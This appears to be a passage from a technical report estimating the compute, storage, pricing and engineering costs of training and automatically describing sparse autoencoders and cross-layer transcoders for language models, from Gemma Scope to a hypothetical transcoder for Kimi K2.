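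Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the passages that activate a latent most strongly were more specific but often failed to cover weaker activations. Descriptions based on a random sample of activating passages scored higher on average, though some were too broad. A program can collect a random sample in a single pass too.

### The bill for a million latents

Suppose the call that writes a description uses $t_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $t_{\text{out}}$ output tokens, and each of $c$ scoring calls uses $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$. With $m$ latents and prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token,

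$$\text{cost} = m\,\big[(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) + c\,(s_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})\big]$$

Paulo and colleagues show the model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens in total. An earlier version of the pipeline, which EleutherAI released in July 2024, added about 400 tokens of instructions and produced descriptions of about 30 tokens. Together, these figures give roughly 1,700 input tokens and 30 output tokens per description.

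The pipeline has two main scoring methods. In detection, a language model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, the program marks certain tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. For 100 passages, detection takes 17,000 input tokens and fuzzing takes 19,600, and each method produces about 240 output tokens. At five passages per call, the two methods together need 40 calls per latent.

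MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* lists Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The frontier model Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. Both models are half price in batch mode, which suits jobs that can wait. Doubleword, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, charges $0.05 and $0.09 for DeepSeek V4 Flash with a 24-hour wait. The table uses these batch prices and assumes the same number of tokens for every model.

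| Model | Describing a million latents | Detection and fuzzing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $88 | $1,870 | $1,960 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $93 | $1,950 | $2,040 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3,700 | $78,100 | $81,800 |

Scoring makes up about 95% of each total. Training a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B on 16 billion tokens takes about 300 H100-hours, or $600. Describing and scoring cost about three times as much, even with the cheapest model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, including $45 for scoring. At that rate, a million latents would cost about $93,000.

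The estimates assume that the model answers without reasoning first. If Opus produced 500 tokens of reasoning before each description, the descriptions would cost $8,700 instead of $3,700. Paulo and colleagues found that reasoning did not significantly improve descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time, did not score much higher than Llama's, so a cheap model may be good enough to write the descriptions.

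### Published prices from 2024

EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But its scoring prices cover only one call per latent, with five passages. Its detection and fuzzing tests use 70 passages each, so running both takes 28 calls per latent. That would bring the total for Claude to about $112,000.

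Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million latents with Llama at $200. This also looks low, because the 40 passages alone would cost about $435 at the price per token implied by their scoring estimates. Scoring the descriptions with both detection and fuzzing on 100 passages per latent would have cost about $12,600 with Llama and $117,000 with Claude. The same scoring costs $1,870 today with DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because of the batch discount. Scoring with frontier models has not become cheaper in the same way. Opus 5.5 would cost $156,000 without the discount.

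### Cheaper scores

About 70% of the input for scoring is instructions repeated in every call. Providers charge less for repeated text they can cache. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Opus 5.5 instead of $4, and the batch discount lowers that price further. Caching all the repeated text would cut the cost of scoring a million latents from $78,100 to about $28,500. However, the repeated part is only about 650 tokens per call, which may be too short for some providers to cache. Putting 20 passages in each call instead of five would lower the cost to about $39,000 without caching, though the model might make more mistakes.

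Researchers can also choose a cheaper test. Simulation, the oldest method, has a model predict how strongly the latent activates at every token. Embedding scoring uses a small model to convert the description and the passages into vectors, then measures whether the activating passages are closer to the description than the other passages are. Paulo and colleagues compared the methods with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The prices below are for Llama in 2024, except for embedding scoring, which uses a smaller model.

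| Method | Input tokens per latent | Cost per million latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 104,900 to 496,900 | $36,000 to $187,000 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $6,760 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $5,880 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | $500 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores matched human ratings more closely than simulation scores did, and fuzzing cost less than a fifth as much. Embedding takes very little compute. Scoring a million latents with the 400-million-parameter model that Paulo and colleagues used would take about two H100-hours at 50% utilisation. But embedding scores correlate weakly with human ratings, so they are more suitable for finding descriptions that need another attempt than for certifying good ones.

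Someone who only wants to know how interpretable a dictionary is overall can score a random sample of its latents. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate the average to within about one point. Scoring that sample by detection and fuzzing costs about $78 with Opus.

### What a good score can miss

Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition latents from example passages. One latent was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A number ending in 5 followed in the examples, so they mistook the latent for one that represents any sum ending in 5. In the circuit, the "6 + 9" latent looks up the result for one pair of digits and feeds it to separate latents for the sum. The wrong label leaves this lookup step out of the explanation.

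The researchers could correct the labels because they could compute each latent's activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. This takes little computation, but most subjects have no complete list of inputs to test. The researchers expect the problem to be much worse for latents related to refusing requests, where the distinctions are less clear.

An ordinary detection test could easily miss the addition error. The wrong description correctly predicts that the latent is active on 36 + 59, and randomly chosen inactive passages rarely contain a sum such as 22 + 13, which would expose the error. EleutherAI warned that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, especially as dictionaries get wider and their latents more specific.

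Descriptions can also be too broad. Many latents seem to make Haiku output the word "during". Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during", and no latent was active on all of them. Giving these latents the same label would hide which contexts each one covers.

Automated interpretability scores can be misleadingly high or low. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines a common benchmark score as the share of held-out passages for which a model correctly predicts whether the latent is active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight latents with scores above 0.9 that never activated on new passages written to activate them, though the way the passages began may explain three of these cases. It also shows latents with scores of 0.6 or less that activated reliably on such passages and mostly looked interpretable.

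### Better descriptions for fewer latents

A more careful test includes prompts that fall just outside the description. DAFI, an agent introduced in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), has a language model write both these and prompts that fit. The agent also amplifies the latent and describes which output tokens become more likely. It then explains how the input and output are related, and revises whatever fails, for up to ten rounds.

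On 250 latents from Gemma Scope, revision raised the share that passed every test from 8% to 80%. Some of this gain may be luck, because the agent keeps the round with the best scores and the paper reports those same scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the descriptions and did most of the judging. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging the same evidence, agreed with 87% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass decisions for output descriptions and 80% for explanations of the link.

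The output description helps readers interpret graphs because a latent often promotes something different from what activates it. Among the 215 latents whose input and output descriptions both passed, the two descriptions had different meanings for 71%. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, an effect that would be harder to understand from a label based only on activating passages.

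DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per latent, roughly 450 times as many as a simple description. If every token is billed at the input price without batch discounts, this costs about 7 cents per latent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3 with Opus, or $68,000 and $3 million for a million latents. The cost falls somewhat as DAFI saves successful revisions. After working on 120 latents, it needed an average of 2.4 rounds on a separate test set instead of 4.0, and its pass rate there rose from 58% to 92%.

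Liu and colleagues also tried to avoid processing a large text collection by feeding the model each token in its vocabulary after a start marker. For a single latent, this needs 87% fewer input tokens than a standard collection of 4.7 million, but for 100 latents their program needed 86% more. The saving is unimportant for a small model, since Gemma 2 2B can process the whole collection in under a minute on an H100. The method is more useful because it can find examples missing from the stored passages. One latent's passages mostly showed the English word "the", but the vocabulary test showed that it also responded to Italian words such as "nel" and "nella". The test can fail when a latent's response depends on context. Another latent responded to none of the 255,994 tokens alone, but to 39 of them after "Despite".

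Researchers can afford expensive descriptions if they describe only the latents in their graphs. The acronym graph that Ameisen and colleagues pruned to 80% of the influence has 55 nodes. If all 55 are different latents, describing them with Opus at full price costs 41 cents, and detection and fuzzing add about $9. Using DAFI with Opus would cost about $170. Describing a million latents in advance, even with the batch discount, would be cheaper than describing them on demand only after about 9,000 such graphs, or more if the graphs share latents.

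The program can still collect examples for the whole dictionary in one pass and store them until researchers need them for a graph. Describing every latent is mainly useful for search, such as finding all the latents related to medicine before choosing prompts. A cheap model can write these descriptions for $88 per million latents, and researchers can reserve careful tests for the latents on which their conclusions depend.

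## What have the largest projects used, and what would a trillion-parameter model need?

Most published dictionaries cover either a small language model or a single layer of a large one. The largest collections with broader coverage come from AI companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. To the team's knowledge, it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, includes residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven models.

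The table lists the largest documented projects. The estimates use the dense formula of $12md$ FLOPs per token, where $m$ is the number of SAE latents and $d$ is the length of the activation vectors.

| Project | Language models | Dictionaries | Tokens per dictionary | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | Over 400, or over 2,000 with all sparsity levels; 30 million latents | 4 to 16 billion | About $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
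| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | 256; 21 million latents | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; estimate $1.0 \times 10^{21}$ per billion tokens |
| Anthropic's largest CLT (2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | One; 30 million latents in total | About 16 billion | Undisclosed |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Over 1 trillion weights | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; estimate $2.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
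| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | 544; 37 million latents | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; estimate $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ per billion tokens |

Coverage tends to shrink as the language model grows. Gemma Scope includes every layer of the 2B and 9B models but only three layers of the 27B model. The Qwen3 collection by He and colleagues covers three points in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only some residual-stream layers of the 8B model. Much larger models have only isolated dictionaries. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and the wide SAEs for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet each covered one layer.

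Llama Scope, the academic project in the table, trained SAEs at three points in each layer, plus a transcoder, each in a narrow and a wide version. The project computed activations during training because it lacked the storage of an industrial lab. It reports that a single A100 is enough to train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model this way. If each of the 256 training runs needed its own full forward passes through Llama, those passes would take about four times as many FLOPs as training the dictionaries.

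Anthropic has not published the number of layers or the activation length of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much compute its CLT took. If Haiku had the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, which is only a guess, the CLT would have taken $2.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, or 115,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. This estimate uses the dense formula because Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented sparse decoding.

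### Do Google's two figures for Gemma Scope agree?

Lieberum and colleagues put the compute for Gemma Scope at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. The blog post in which Lieberum and colleagues announced the collection instead gives about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the larger model that generated some of Gemma's training signal. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Gemma 2 9B has 9.2 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion. At six FLOPs per parameter per token,

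$$0.20 \times 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 6.3 \times 10^{22}$$

$$0.15 \times 6 \times (9.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) = 6.6 \times 10^{22}$$

The two statements agree to within about 5%.

The list of SAEs in the release provides a third estimate. Adding up $12md$ times the number of tokens for every combination of location and width gives $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Each combination comes in about five sparsity levels, judging by the counts of over 400 and over 2,000, so the total is about $6 \times 10^{22}$. This leaves almost no room in Google's figures for failed runs and tuning, so they may cover only the final runs, or the widest SAEs may have fewer than five sparsity levels.

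SAEs with a million latents account for about 30% of the total FLOPs, even though they exist at only six of the locations. The 131,000-latent SAEs at every layer of Gemma 2 9B account for half.

The $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs of training would take 33,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, which would cost only 67,000 dollars at 2 dollars per hour. Renting 20 pebibytes of storage at the cloud snapshot price of 1.71 dollars per terabyte per day would cost 38,500 dollars a day, so two days of storage would cost more than all the training.

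Lieberum and colleagues, by contrast, calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. For one location in Gemma 2 9B, computing 8 billion activations takes about 80 H100-hours, or $160, and storing them at 32 bits per number takes 115 terabytes. For ten days of storage to cost a tenth of that $160, the price would have to be about 1.4 cents per terabyte per day, less than a hundredth of the snapshot price. A company with its own hard disks might get close to this. Google's forward passes may also have been less efficient than the formula assumes, which would make recomputing more expensive. Their advice to save all activations still does not apply to a group that rents its disks.

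### Gemma Scope 2 and the cost of extra layers

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) lists the dictionaries in the second collection but gives no total for compute. Every layer of the five models has SAEs at three points, as well as two kinds of transcoder. These come with 16,000 and 256,000 latents and at two levels of sparsity. Four layers in each model have a wider choice of dictionaries, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents.

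If each width had the same number of training tokens as in the first collection, the dictionaries for the base models would take about $2.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, nearly four times as much as Gemma Scope, or 126,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. This assumption is plausible given the storage figure. Four vectors per layer for all five models take up about 10 megabytes per token at 32 bits per number, so 110 petabytes would hold some 11 billion tokens. The collection also has a version of every dictionary for the chat models. McDougall and colleagues started training these from the finished dictionaries for the base models, which made training converge faster.

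The collection includes two kinds of dictionary that span several layers, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A crosscoder reconstructs activations from several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each model, but they trained CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models.

McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels, so FLOPs grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The number of weights still grows with the square, so they split the decoder across many devices. They kept few copies of each weight because devices that hold copies have to add up their gradients after each batch.

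They also avoid training the multi-layer dictionaries from scratch by starting with latents from single-layer dictionaries. They trained the single-layer dictionaries with the Matryoshka method, which orders the latents so that the first few thousand work as a smaller dictionary. To build a multi-layer dictionary, their program goes through the layers from first to last and takes the leading latents from each. For each latent it takes, it excludes the most similar latents in later layers, so that the new dictionary does not start with several copies of one concept. Training the combined dictionary starts with a high target for the number of active latents, which falls to the final value over 50,000 steps.

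This shortened training, though McDougall and colleagues do not say by how much. In the crosscoder they examined, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that the single-layer latents were good approximations of the final ones.

Memory and programming effort seem more likely than FLOPs to have been the reason for stopping at 1 billion parameters. The wider CLTs have 512,000 latents, apparently in total across all layers. A CLT of that width for the 27B model would have 92 billion weights, and training it densely on 8 billion tokens would add only about 2% to the compute estimate for the single-layer dictionaries. If the 512,000 latents are per layer, though, the same CLT would have 5.7 trillion weights and would take more compute than everything else in the collection.

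### A cross-layer transcoder for Kimi K2

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, 61 layers and activation vectors of 7,168 numbers. It uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. As a base case, take a CLT with the same width and number of tokens as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent has one encoder vector and an average of 31 decoder vectors, so the CLT has

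$$(3 \times 10^7) \times 7{,}168 \times 32 \approx 6.9 \times 10^{12} \text{ weights}$$

This is nearly seven times as many as the language model itself. Dense training on 16 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{12}) \times (1.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 6.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOPs}$$

or 367,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. That is about eleven times the compute for Gemma Scope and would cost about 730,000 dollars. Pretraining Kimi K2 took about

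$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOPs}$$

so the CLT would need 22% of the pretraining compute.

The weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 110 TB in full precision, which would fill 1,376 H100s and leave no room for intermediate results. Training on that many GPUs would take about 11 days. Storing the weights and gradients in 16 bits would lower the minimum to about 1,030 GPUs.

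At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, running the model on 16 billion tokens to collect activations would take about 2,600 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the total. But Goodfire saved one vector per token, and a CLT needs 122. Storing all 122 for every token would take 28 petabytes at 16 bits per number.

Computing activations during training looks better here. Training the CLT over 11 days would use about 17,000 tokens per second, and Goodfire's node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 per second. About ten extra GPUs could therefore supply activations to more than a thousand training GPUs, if the network could carry the 29 gigabytes they would produce each second.

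Traffic between the GPUs that train the CLT is a harder problem. If each GPU holds a share of the latents, summing the partial reconstructions for 61 layers requires sending about 1.7 megabytes per token. This takes 140 microseconds over a 100-gigabit connection, while the arithmetic takes 30 microseconds on a GPU that holds 2.5 billion weights. This arrangement therefore can't realistically reach 50% utilisation unless the network is at least five times as fast. Splitting the decoder by output dimension, as ByteDance did, would avoid most of this traffic.

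### How far the estimate can move

The next table changes the base case in one or two respects at a time.

| Project | Weights | H100-hours | Share of pretraining FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: CLT, 30 million latents, 16 billion tokens | 6.9 trillion | 367,000 | 22% |
| 3 million latents | 0.69 trillion | 37,000 | 2.2% |
| 3 billion tokens | 6.9 trillion | 69,000 | 4.2% |
| 100 million latents, 40 billion tokens | 23 trillion | 3.1 million | 185% |
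| 7.5% utilisation | 6.9 trillion | 2.4 million | 22% |
| Each latent writes to at most five layers | 1.3 trillion | 67,000 | 4% |
| Sparse decoding, arithmetic only | 6.9 trillion | 3,800 | 0.2% |
| Per-layer transcoders, 30 million latents in total | 0.43 trillion | 23,000 | 1.4% |

Draye and colleagues' CLT for Llama-3.2-1B ran at about 7.5% utilisation on a single machine. At the same rate, the CLT for Kimi K2 would cost nearly 5 million dollars.

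The figure for sparse decoding can't be achieved in practice, because it includes little more than the encoder's forward pass and leaves out Adam's weight updates. For 6.9 trillion weights, those updates take at least 57 GPU-seconds per batch. With batches of 8,192 tokens, they add up to 31,000 H100-hours, eight times as much as the arithmetic.

Measured speed-ups are smaller still. ByteDance made each step 2.9 times as fast by combining sparse decoding with a better split of the decoder. The same factor would reduce the base case to about 127,000 H100-hours, or $250,000. Given what is known, a fair range for a CLT of this size seems to be from 127,000 to 2.4 million H100-hours, where the upper figure assumes low utilisation. The whole range comes from differences in the quality of the code.

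The other large uncertainty is how wide the CLT would need to be. Thirty million latents is only 490,000 per layer. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, and a CLT with that many in every layer would have 2 billion in total. Training it densely on 16 billion tokens would take 15 times the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2.

Per-layer transcoders need a sixteenth of the base case's compute and are much easier to fit in memory. Each layer's transcoder takes 113 GB to train in full precision, so two H100s could train the layers one at a time, although that would take well over a year. The graphs would be less compact than with a CLT, as McDougall and colleagues found on one acronym prompt for Gemma 3 1B.

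Their method of starting from single-layer dictionaries could be a compromise. How much it would save is unknown, but if, for illustration, a CLT that started from finished per-layer transcoders needed a tenth of the usual tokens, the two stages together would take about 60,000 H100-hours.

In 16-bit precision, the finished CLT would take up 14 TB of disk space, and its encoders alone would fill the memory of more than five H100s. Describing and scoring all 30 million latents would cost about $59,000 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. With Claude Opus 5.5 it would cost $2.5 million, over three times the cost of training the CLT at 50% utilisation.

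Training one SAE on one layer takes far less compute. With a million latents and 3 billion tokens, it takes about 150 H100-hours, less than a third of the GPU time Goodfire used to collect that many activations.

### What mixture-of-experts layers change

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. In nearly all its layers, 384 small MLPs called experts replace the usual single MLP, and a router picks eight of them for each token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that adding experts lets a model grow without a proportional increase in computation per token.

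Adding experts doesn't increase the compute a dictionary needs either, as long as its width stays the same. A transcoder predicts the combined output of a layer's experts, so each latent needs one decoder vector for that layer rather than one for each of 384 experts. At a fixed width, the compute depends on the number of layers and the length of the activation vectors. In an example from *Qwen-Scope*, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, but its activation vectors have 2,048 numbers, the same as those of the dense 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. An SAE with 32,000 latents therefore needs the same compute per token for either model.

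A dense model with a trillion parameters would be much wider and deeper than Kimi K2, with perhaps 128 layers and vectors of 25,600 numbers. The base-case CLT would then take $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, seven times as many as for Kimi K2, but about 5% of the compute needed to pretrain the dense model on the same 15.5 trillion tokens. A dictionary for a mixture-of-experts model therefore takes less compute than one for a dense model of the same size, but more relative to pretraining.

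This comparison assumes that both models need equally wide dictionaries. A mixture-of-experts model may need more latents than a dense model with the same vector length, since its experts can store more knowledge. The Qwen team seems to have expected this. It used 16 latents per dimension for the dense models, and added SAEs with 64 per dimension for the mixture-of-experts models to capture finer detail. At 64 per dimension, Kimi K2's 61 layers would have 28 million latents, close to the base case. No direct evidence yet shows that this is enough.

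Mixture-of-experts models also use GPUs less efficiently, which affects any comparison in GPU-hours. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared small models that had from 1 to 32 experts. Average utilisation fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32, and the models with 32 experts typically took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as matched models with one.

If pretraining Kimi K2 also ran at 22% utilization, a CLT trained at 50% utilization would take about a tenth as many GPU-hours as pretraining, rather than 22% as many. At the 7.5% utilization measured for the Llama CLT, it would take about two-thirds as many. These estimates are rough because Moonshot AI's system may well have been more efficient than the small experiments.

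### Does the relative cost rise or fall with model size?

The answer depends on whether the dictionary grows with the model. For a CLT with $M$ latents in total, trained on $T_{\text{CLT}}$ tokens, the cost relative to pretraining is

$$\frac{\text{CLT training}}{\text{pretraining}} = \frac{M d\,(L+3)}{2 N_{\text{active}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{CLT}}}{T_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. In an ordinary dense model, $N_{\text{active}}$ is roughly $12Ld^2$. With a fixed number of latents, the first fraction is then close to $M/24d$, so the relative cost falls as the vectors get longer.

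If every layer instead has a fixed number of latents per dimension, $M$ grows in proportion to $Ld$, and the first fraction grows in proportion to the number of layers. Under the same assumption, the fraction for per-layer dictionaries stays constant, because their total size grows at the same rate as the language model's.

The table applies the exact formulas to three models. The last two rows assume 16 latents per dimension in each layer and one dictionary training token per thousand pretraining tokens.

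| Cost relative to pretraining | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same CLT for each: 30 million latents, 16 billion tokens | 310% | 52% | 22% |
| CLT that grows with the model | 1.2% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Per-layer transcoders that grow with the model | 0.17% | 0.19% | 0.31% |

The second row is the more realistic comparison for CLTs, because larger models probably represent more concepts. If they do, CLTs need more compute relative to pretraining as models get deeper, unless sparse decoding or a limit on the number of layers per latent removes the extra factor of $L$. Per-layer transcoders need well under 1% of pretraining compute throughout.

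All these shares would also fall if developers trained the same models on more text and the dictionaries didn't then need more tokens. Developers trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens and Kimi K2 on nearly eight times as many, and this difference accounts for much of the decline in the first row.

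## How much engineering work is involved?

FLOP counts don't include the work of writing the code, debugging it and choosing its settings. Few projects publish how many hours this work took, so the main evidence is the number of people involved.

| Project | People | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | 10 authors | Seven wrote code, trained SAEs or prepared the release |
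| Circuit tracing at Anthropic (Ameisen and colleagues) | 27 authors, 8 of them core contributors | Includes separate work on methods, infrastructure and the graph interface |
| Open-source library for attribution graphs (Anthropic) | 2 developers, 2 mentors | The developers were research fellows |
| Replications of circuit tracing (Lindsey and colleagues) | 18 authors, 11 of them core contributors | Five organisations |
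| CLT-Forge (Draye and colleagues) | 11 authors | Mostly academic groups |

Author counts are a weak proxy for person-months. An author may have worked on a project for a week or a year, and some of the necessary work happened earlier or elsewhere. Gemma Scope relied on an existing interpretability codebase, and Anthropic's Systems team supported the computing cluster for circuit tracing. Adding up the rows would also count some people more than once, since Ameisen and Lindsey appear in three of them.

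Even so, labour probably costs more than compute in many projects. At the $50 an hour assumed earlier for a researcher, one month of full-time work from each of the seven Gemma Scope engineers would cost about $61,000, nearly as much as the $67,000 needed to rent GPUs for all the training.

Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet was a larger effort, with a rough upper limit of 126 person-months. This assumes that all 18 people on its interpretability team in June 2024 worked on nothing else for the seven months between its dictionary learning papers of October 2023 and May 2024. The team was a large part of the field. An estimate published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in April 2024 put the number of full-time mechanistic interpretability positions worldwide at perhaps 50.

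### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) gives two examples of this work. One is shuffling the activations, which was trivial while they fitted on a single GPU. When they no longer did, the team chose a method that was quick to write, splitting the work into many jobs that each read the entire dataset and wrote out a share of the shuffled result. This took hours at first, then days as the dataset grew to 100 TB.

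If each job can hold 100 GB in memory, shuffling 100 TB takes 1,000 jobs. Each job reads the full 100 TB, so together they read 100 petabytes. At one gigabyte per second, each job needs 28 hours.

The replacement shuffles the data in three passes. In the first, each job reads only its share of the data, shuffles it and deals it into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs contain the data for the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the next hundredth, and so on. This turns one 100 TB shuffle into 100 separate shuffles of 1 TB each. A second pass reduces the pieces to 10 GB, which fit in memory, and a third shuffles each piece. The three passes read 300 TB in total, less than 1/300 of what the original method read.

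The team knew from the start that a better method existed, but it avoids investing heavily in infrastructure until a research idea succeeds, because many ideas fail. The team may not have needed a full shuffle. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million and guessed, without testing it, that a perfect shuffle would not help much.

Anthropic's other example is collecting passages that show what each latent responds to. Its program searches 100 million tokens for the strongest activations of millions of latents, along with some random ones. It then has to calculate how each latent responds to the surrounding tokens, but the activations this requires are scattered across the whole dataset. The team added another pass that copies the activations needed for each group of latents into one file, so that later jobs can read only those activations.

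### Training on several GPUs

Ordinary data parallelism needs little extra code, but it puts a full copy of the dictionary on every GPU. Even the CLT for Llama-3.2-1B is too large to fit on one GPU. Draye and colleagues note that libraries using this method train CLTs only for small models such as GPT-2.

A standard alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, divides the weights among the GPUs and reassembles them part by part whenever a GPU needs them. Draye and colleagues found it a poor fit for CLTs because, for a batch of 4,096 tokens, it would have to send all 20 billion weights between GPUs, while the reconstructions for that batch contain only 134 million numbers. Their code therefore keeps each latent's weights on one GPU and exchanges reconstructions.

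How SAE training is divided among GPUs affects how the program loads data. With data parallelism, each GPU loads different activations, but when the GPUs divide the latents, they must all load the same ones. The best arrangement depends on the SAE's width. Lieberum and colleagues used data parallelism for SAEs with 16,384 latents, because loading data took longer than updating the weights, and divided the wider SAEs among the chips.

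Gemma Scope also required writing a system to supply the data. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without delays requires reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk, and the project trained several at once for each location in the model. A group of servers therefore read the activations once and passed them to all the training jobs. Because jobs could crash or run at different speeds, each kept a record of the batches it had processed, and the servers went through the data again for any job that had fallen behind.

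Draye and colleagues list four earlier open-source projects for training CLTs, in addition to Anthropic's unpublished code. A new project can start from one of the open-source libraries, which should save much of the work if its model and hardware are similar to those the library was written for.

### Silent faults

The faults that take the most engineering work let a program finish instead of stopping it immediately. When chanind-goodfire first tested eleven combinations of numerical precision, all of them ran out of memory at the same SAE width. Taken at face value, this meant that lower precision saved no useful memory.

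The training program used nearly twice as much memory as it needed because it kept a few small quantities, such as biases, in 32 bits for safety. Combining a 32-bit bias with a 16-bit array produces a 32-bit array, and the program did this with its largest array, which has an entry for every pair of token and latent. With 262,144 latents and 4,096 tokens, one such array takes 4 GiB in 32 bits and 2 GiB in 16, and training needs several of them. Converting the small quantities to 16 bits before combining them lowered peak memory from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB and doubled the number of latents that fit on the GPU.

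A researcher who missed this fault might have rented twice as many GPUs. Recipes with very different memory needs all had the same limit, which suggested that something was wrong. Calculating the expected memory use in advance and comparing it with a short run is an easy way to catch such errors.

Other faults, such as activations matched to the wrong tokens or an L0 far from its target, reduce quality without affecting memory or the training loss. If one is found only after training the 5-million-latent CLT for Gemma 2 9B, repeating the run costs about $7,700 at 50% utilisation. A trial of the whole pipeline on 1% of the tokens costs $77.

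### Tuning

Published compute figures often cover one successful run, but finding the right settings can take several runs. With JumpReLU, for example, researchers may need several runs to find the penalty that gives the L0 they want, as the Goodfire study's missed target showed. Five full attempts at the Gemma 2 9B CLT would cost $38,400, compared with $7,700 for one.

Shorter trials use less compute but can give misleading results. In the Goodfire study, a shorter run in full precision had an L0 close to that of the full run, but with 8-bit optimizer state the shorter run's L0 was nearly five times as high.

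Trials on narrower dictionaries have a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues could use the same penalty for every CLT on their small research model, but on Claude 3.5 Haiku they had to increase it with width to stop L0 from rising. They trained CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million latents, so they could observe this trend before the largest run. The narrower CLTs add little compute because they also need fewer tokens. If tokens grow in proportion to width, training CLTs with 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 million latents takes, in total, only about 12% of the compute needed for the one with 30 million.

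Lieberum and colleagues reduced tuning by rescaling the activations from each location to the same average size. Raw activations can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so a penalty that works at one layer may not work at another. After rescaling, settings transferred more reliably between locations, and the same learning rate worked for every SAE in the collection.

### When does a week of optimisation pay for itself?

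Measured utilisation varies widely. It was about 7.5% for the Llama CLT, 18% for Goodfire's million-latent SAE and 50.8% for an SAE that Lieberum and colleagues trained after optimising their code. Suppose that a run takes $H$ H100-hours at 50% utilisation and that optimisation raises utilisation from $u_1$ to $u_2$. If the work costs $W$ and an H100-hour costs $p$, the number of runs $n$ needed to recover the cost is

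$$n = \frac{W}{p\,H\left(\dfrac{0.5}{u_1} - \dfrac{0.5}{u_2}\right)}$$

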